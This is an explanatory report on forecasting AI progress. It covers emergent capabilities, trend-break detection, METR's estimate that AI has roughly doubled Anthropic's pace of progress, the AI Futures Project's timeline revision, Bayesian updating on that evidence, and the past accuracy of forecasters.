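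| Year | Chance of an error at each step | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 73% |

Someone tracking the error rate would see steady progress throughout, but if the agent were given 50 test jobs a year, it would probably complete none in year 0 and about 14 in year 2.

The jump matters because a company that wants a working program, or a criminal who wants to break into a network, gains little from an agent that gets 45 steps right and five wrong. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure policymakers care about may be inherently all-or-nothing. They also found that scoring by probability did not remove the jump on two standard tests, CommonsenseQA and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

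Measuring reliability at each step can give forecasters early warning, because that reliability starts to improve long before whole jobs succeed. The formula is only a rough guide. An agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them and finish more jobs than the formula predicts, but an agent that cannot do one of the 50 steps will finish none, however good it is at the other 49.

Measured time horizons can be far from what the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which was then a record. If errors came at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so a forecaster who needed an agent to be reliable would have seen no jump.

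### Predicting a skill before it appears

Skills that current models already show are the easiest to forecast. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on such skills from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Methods for forecasting skills that have barely appeared, or have not appeared at all, don't work nearly as far ahead.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled 77 models from 21 families to extrapolate performance, because a single family usually comes in only three to five sizes, too few to trace a steep curve. Three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves linking these numbers to success on four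 tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

Ruan and colleagues usually tested the method by fitting the curve to 47 weaker models and using it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. On the emergent tasks, the predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from training compute. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still accurate. The method worked even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, but it needs scores at least that high.

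Snell and colleagues tried to predict skills that the available models did not show at all. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. The researchers described a model's score as a line that stays flat until the loss L falls below some point E and then rises:

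score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score at chance level and A is the steepness of the rise. They measured how E changed with the number of training examples D, fitted the curve E = k × (log D)^α + C, and extended it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives a forecast of the loss at which a model will show the skill without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to versions with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and checked it against those with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early the method works, they then withheld the strongest of the small models. They could still predict the skill 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but only about twice ahead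 on the other two benchmarks. A developer that quadruples its training compute every year would therefore get about six months to a year of warning.

Snell and colleagues could check their forecasts on all four benchmarks because larger models had already shown the skill. They also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model is that large, so nobody can check this forecast. They warn that fine-tuning may be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

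Other researchers use finer-grained scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) follows a common two-step method that predicts a large model's loss on a task from smaller models, then converts that loss into accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to extrapolate from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming any particular curve. Its forecasts for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve. But a low average error can hide a missed jump. A method that was exactly right on 65 tasks and missed a 60-point jump on the last would have an average error of less than one point.

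In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores on 38 past models. The method they chose uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. For the start of 2026, they forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, for an agent with a simple set-up, and 87% for a state-of-the-art agent. The set-up made a difference of 33 points at a single date. They said both forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models work on a problem for longer.

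Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for warning signs inside small models as they learned to copy during training. When a sequence begins to repeat, a model that can copy predicts that it will continue as it did before. The part of the network that does this relies on a simpler part, which looks back at the previous token and forms earlier. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point. The time at which the simpler part formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to copy, and it gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, about 15% of the training run. The best rule based on the loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

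Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to two new set-ups. The skill appeared within the predicted window in 10 of 10 runs in the first and 9 of 10 in the second. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful in its own right, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the models had no way to learn copying. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output. The study is a single-author preprint on very small models, and it tests a skill whose building blocks researchers already understood. To use the method on a skill such as running a research project, researchers would first have to identify its building blocks.

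### Why a change of trend comes to light late

Most of these methods assume that developers will keep training models in much the same way. But a general acceleration may come from a new way of training, as it did with reasoning models, so analysts also look for one in the trend of record scores. They fit one straight line to the scores, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying different dates for the break. If the two lines fit much better than their extra flexibility would explain, analysts conclude that the pace has changed.

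Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, going from 8 points a year to 15. That finding uses data up to December 2025, twenty months after the break. In the same month, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, described progress as linear. It estimated a single pace equivalent to about 13 points a year on the ECI's scale. A single line was therefore still a reasonable summary even with more than a year of data after the break.

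Some of the delay is unavoidable. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles, adding an extra 1.25 points each month. A new model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the frontier takes two or three months to rise clearly above the old trend. After three months it is 3.75 points above the trend, but a single step of 3.75 points would produce the same result. After six months, the faster pace would put the frontier 7.5 points above the trend, while a single step would leave it at 3.75. Analysts can begin to tell the two apart only then, and only if developers have released new record-holders in the meantime.

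The estimated pace also depends on where the analyst starts the line. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in the same table. A year later, the three rates would give about 19, 37 and 92 hours. The latest start date reflects recent progress best, but it leaves the fewest models from which to estimate the rate. (METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

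A steeper line on METR's chart might not mean that AI is improving equally fast at ordinary work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR's original tasks were tidy and self-contained, with clear measures of success. METR gave the longer tasks an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and scored writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

Even the shape of the curve is disputed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with two S-shaped curves, one for models' basic abilities and one for reasoning. On this view, reasoning models produced most of the gains of the previous two years, and progress will soon level off unless there is another breakthrough of the same size. But the levelling-off is an assumption of the two-curve model, and the paper judges the model's fit on the same data it used to draw the curves.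 The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so a good fit to past data cannot show whether progress will stay exponential or level off. The ECI showed no plateau by September 2026.

A monitor can also miss an acceleration by updating its baseline too often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers a threshold for AI that makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, and argues that the trend must come from a fixed period. If progress becomes 50% faster every year, its pace is always 1.5 times the previous year's, well below the threshold, but after four years it is more than five times the first year's.

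### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and its scores appeared to break the company's trend. Anthropic fitted bent lines to its version of the ECI. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Two months at the new pace would equal more than eight months at the old one, hence the claim of eight months of progress in two. With the bend one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose only from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86.

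The larger figure depended almost entirely on Mythos itself, because there was hardly any other data after the break. The two models' scores, read from Anthropic's chart, were about 153 and 161, a gain that would have taken six months at the old pace, not eight. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's public scale and argued that it was much less impressive there. His result is also uncertain, because he used a Claude model for the conversion and at least one older model's score did not match Epoch AI's published figure. Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

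Whether the faster pace would last also depended on what caused the gain. Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify to human researchers, without significant help from AI, but withheld the details. Mythos may have been a larger model than the Opus series. If so, the gain could have been a single step, with later models returning to the old pace. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

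METR's time horizon measurements could not show how large the jump was, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, two more months of growth would have raised that to about 19 hours, and eight and a half months' worth would have raised it to about 90. METR could only say that an early version of Mythos reached at least 16 hours, which is consistent with both.

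Later evidence favoured the smaller estimate. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times from unreleased Anthropic models, close to the 1.86 that Anthropic had found with the earlier break. Even the top of METR's range was well below 4.28. Anyone who in April took the eight months of progress in two months as the new trend would have expected progress more than twice as fast as METR later found.

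## How likely do forecasters think an AI-driven acceleration is?

Until late 2026, even forecasters who expected AI to transform AI research mostly thought it had sped up progress only slightly. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mainly because of AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, said it now expected largely automated AI research in 2027. Its most bullish member had previously given that only even odds of happening before 2029. How much other forecasters should change their views depends on how the feedback between AI and AI research works, and on how much they can trust METR's single estimate.

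### A loop that can speed up, hold steady or fade

In an AI-driven acceleration, AI helps researchers do more each month, the extra research produces better AI, and the better AI helps more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the end point, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks this could come soon but is not inevitable. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an earlier pilot study, explains that forecasters care because some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

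Diminishing returns counteract the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement tends to take more work. Acceleration depends on AI's help growing faster than the work each improvement takes.

As a simplified example, suppose that AI counts as twice as good when it lets a company do twice as much research per month, and that the first such doubling takes a year. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, it will take nine months, because the company now works twice as fast. If it needs three times as much, it will take eighteen months even at the faster pace.

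| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the top row, each doubling is so much faster than the last that an unlimited number would theoretically fit into four years. In practice, something would stop them, such as a shortage of computing power. In the bottom row, AI keeps helping more, but progress still slows down. A July 2026 METR post by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discusses a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for an acceleration to sustain itself.

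Bottlenecks can also limit the loop. If AI made 80% of a research project ten times as fast and left the other 20% unchanged, the whole project would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than five times as fast, because the other 20% would still take just as long. Waiting for experiments to run might be part of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

A company whose progress has doubled in speed could be at the start of an explosive acceleration, or it could already have gained most of what AI can offer until some bottleneck is removed. Forecasters need to know whether the speed-up is growing, which requires measuring it on at least two dates.

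### Expectations before November

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Neither had Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos would mean. One reading is that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all AI assistance but each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post's author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but would have radically shortened their timelines if persuaded it had happened. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether the gain had happened rather than what would follow from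 it.

Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone had already more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). He started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output grows less than code output. In one common economic model, if coding contributes a third of the value of research, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of eight is two.

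The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, the real gain in code is fourfold, and the same model gives a research gain of only about 1.6 times. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, thought before METR's study that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he looked partly at the revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If one company starts with revenue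 of $100 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Measurements of a single company avoid this problem, which is one reason METR's study changed more minds than the public trends had.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

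METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

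METR based its main figure, a 1.9-fold faster rise in AECI scores, on data that included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, had given a lower estimate of about 1.7 without recent unreleased models.

The confidence interval around the 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better guide. METR's own range for the true figure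 is 1.3 to 3.

According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, a doubling would be surprising because more research effort usually brings diminishing returns and much of AI progress comes from using more computing power. METR therefore thought a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which left AI's help as the leading candidate. Interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff were consistent with this.

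METR guessed that AI's share was about 80% but called that figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, part of the 1.9 reflects changes that AI did not cause and that may not recur.

METR listed reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The benchmark index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had at times understated the growth in real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

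thezvi takes Anthropic's redactions to mean that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That is possible, since METR's staff saw the evidence and still settled on a doubling. But METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report disagreements within METR's team as well. An outsider therefore has good reason to give the doubling more weight than the public data alone would justify, but no way to work out how much more.

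### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures in the preceding months. Its August Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI's help, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The private version of the August report was less clear-cut. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"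 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

These numbers don't all estimate the same thing, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 isn't necessarily a trend. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with its own past pace, while the August report's factor of two compares the pace of research using AI to the pace of the same research without it. The two can differ even if both are correct. If ideas had become harder to find and progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of its old pace, a company moving at 1.6 times the old pace would be going twice as fast as it would without AI. If better ideas from people had instead raised the pace to 1.9 times its old level without any help from AI, the August report's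 kind of factor would be one.

In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because, he said, the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

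### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best unreleased model estimated that they were on average around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

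People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on what they are asked. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

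Still, a twelvefold gain for employees and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the rest no faster, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

The same reasoning explains why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast revision of 10 November, treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress as much bigger news than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. Suppose half of progress comes from using more training compute, which is still growing at its old rate, and half from better methods. For total progress to go 1.7 times as fast, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast. If experiments also compete for limited computing power, so that four times the labour only doubles the pace of research, 2.4 times the pace takes almost six times the labour. These numbers are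 only illustrative, but under any similar assumptions a modest acceleration of progress implies a lot of help from AI.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Roughly, progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a gain of 0.9, and they attributed 80% of that gain, or 0.72, to AI. They estimated that this put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

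The group had published forecasts less than three months earlier. Its computer model simulates how AI gradually automates AI research, and each forecaster supplies their own assumptions. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

The group's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason they changed their forecasts.

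They reached 2027 by several routes.

| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' reports of how much AI helps them, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
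| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each extra point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method estimates how good AI already is at this skill and projects it forward at the recent rate of progress. This gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the method's settings. The method does not assume that automation will speed up progress further, so the date is too late for anyone who expects the feedback loop to strengthen.

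The labour-uplift method gives the latest date, but it relies on self-reports that METR considers weak. If employees exaggerate AI's help, the true date could be later still. However, the authors also see reasons to think uplift will grow faster than exponentially, which would bring the date forward. Respondents to METR's survey expected slower-than-exponential growth. They put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, whereas exponential growth at the earlier rate would give about 3.1.

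The method based on ECI points starts from the observation that each point must recently have added more to the speed of research than the one before, and it extends that increase in a straight line. If the self-reports are accurate, some of the speed-up was already present a year ago, and the line reaches SAR in December 2027. If AI had no meaningful effect a year ago, the whole speed-up happened in twelve months, so the line is steeper and reaches SAR in July instead.

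Todd reached a similar result after looking at Anthropic's automation data following METR's report. thezvi quotes him as expecting Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. The revision also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, arrives in about a year. But the model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosive acceleration, so its result isn't evidence that they will.

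The filtered model starts with runs of the existing model under many combinations of assumptions and keeps only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, and half of the remaining runs reached SAR by February 2027.

That date deserves less weight than the others. The model's assumptions made a speed-up this large very unlikely, so the runs that survive filtering are ones in which several unusual things happened together. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs match the observation for the wrong reasons. METR's interviews also give some reason to doubt them. Staff said AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, but AI with a median researcher's judgement should arguably be doing more by itself.

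Adding a second measurement, a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May 2026, moved the forecast date for SAR later. It ruled out many runs in which the speed-up from AI had grown from almost nothing to 1.7 times within six months, and the remaining runs had slower growth.

The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods agree on 2027, but this agreement is weaker support than it appears because they share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's data about itself, and two use the same self-reports. If Anthropic's recent progress was a run of good luck, most of these dates will be too early. The authors also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions. They had tried to find out why their model's predictions had been so far off, but reached no firm answer.

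### How far should one observation move a forecast?

An event to which a model gave less than 4% is evidence against the model only if some alternative made the event more likely. Suppose a forecaster starts with 80% confidence in the old model and 20% in a faster one. The old model gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 times a 4% chance, and the faster model gave it 40%. If the forecaster then learns for certain that the speed-up happened:

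chance of the faster model = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.080 / 0.112 ≈ 71%

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the faster model. The observation is ten times as likely under that model, so the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

Someone who initially gave the faster model a 5% probability would end at about 34%, and someone who initially gave it 80% would end at about 98%. This helps explain why people reacted so differently to METR's report. thezvi, for example, made only minor updates, having already made major ones when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own progress.

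However, the evidence for the speed-up is only a study's estimate, which could be 1.7 even if the true figure is lower. Suppose the study would report a speed-up of at least 1.7 in 80% of cases where the true figure was that high, and in some cases where it was lower.

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of the report under the faster model | Chance of the report under the old model | Confidence in the faster model afterwards |
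|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 3.2% | 71% |
| 5% | 35% | 8% | 52% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

A real speed-up of this size is very unlikely under the old model, so even a modest rate of false alarms would account for most of the reports expected under that model. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the report is only about twice as likely under the faster model, and it raises the forecaster's probability for that model from 20% to 33%. Missing some real speed-ups matters less. In the top row, a fifth of them go undetected and the probability still reaches 71%.

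It is hard to say which row is closest to METR's study. The 1.7 comes from multiplying two uncertain estimates and is close to the middle of the range, so the true value could easily be lower. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 using METR's 1.4 for all developers, or 2.6 using its upper figure of 3. If the pace at Anthropic had doubled but AI caused only half of the gain, it would be 1.5. A study like this could well produce an estimate of 1.7 if the true value were 1.5, but it would be much less likely to do so if the true value were 1.1. A forecaster who had expected 1.1 therefore has more reason to change their mind than the last row of the table suggests, even if they doubt the exact figure.

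If Anthropic's promised analysis also gives a figure near two but uses the same benchmark scores, it will add little new evidence, because it will repeat any error in those scores. A forecaster who counted it as independent would multiply the odds twice for largely the same evidence. A comparable investigation at another developer, or a measure of research results that does not depend on benchmarks, would add much more.

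## How have forecasters fared when AI progress surprised them?

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with the results. Most forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, and some results fell outside nearly the whole range they had thought plausible. Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks have been both too high and too low. These records help in judging forecasts of ordinary progress, but they help little in deciding who is right when one forecaster gives an extreme jump a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%.

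### A record that arrived on the deadline

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model in 2021 solved 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly at classifying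 images altered to fool them.

The MATH forecast had looked bold at the time. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, but models reached that level three years early. The record-breaking result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

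Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, but this explains only part of the miss. Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, had published his own predictions. He thought a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to estimate the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance that models would score above 50.3% by then.

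Some forecasters did much better the following year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, but Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods could already have achieved 74.2% when they made that forecast.

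### Four surprises in the persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four on AI benchmarks and competitions. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

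| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions all depend on how quickly language models improve at reasoning, so one mistake about that could account for all four surprises. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

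Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views about catastrophic risks this century, so these results don't show whose long-term forecasts to believe.

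### Panels since 2025

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Many members of a panel can therefore disagree with its median forecast.

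The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test. The institute will count that score even if models do worse on later editions, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low.

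According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, that edition had 15 problems. No model had solved more than one of them when the panel made its forecasts, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Since several companies test their models and only the best score counts, the chance that at least one model sets a record by luck is higher than that. The experts did underestimate the record, but the models' underlying skill may have improved less than their scores did.

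The panel's forecast of time horizons has not yet resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

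Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean one doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than METR's average for the 50% time horizon since 2019 and less than half as fast as that horizon's rate since 2024. At the faster rate, the 80% horizon would have reached about 11 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic had announced Mythos thirteen days before the survey opened, so most of the growth that the median expert expected by December had already happened, although METR had not yet published the measurement.

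A group that expected much faster progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with results at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of the 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

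| Measure | When first asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
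| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

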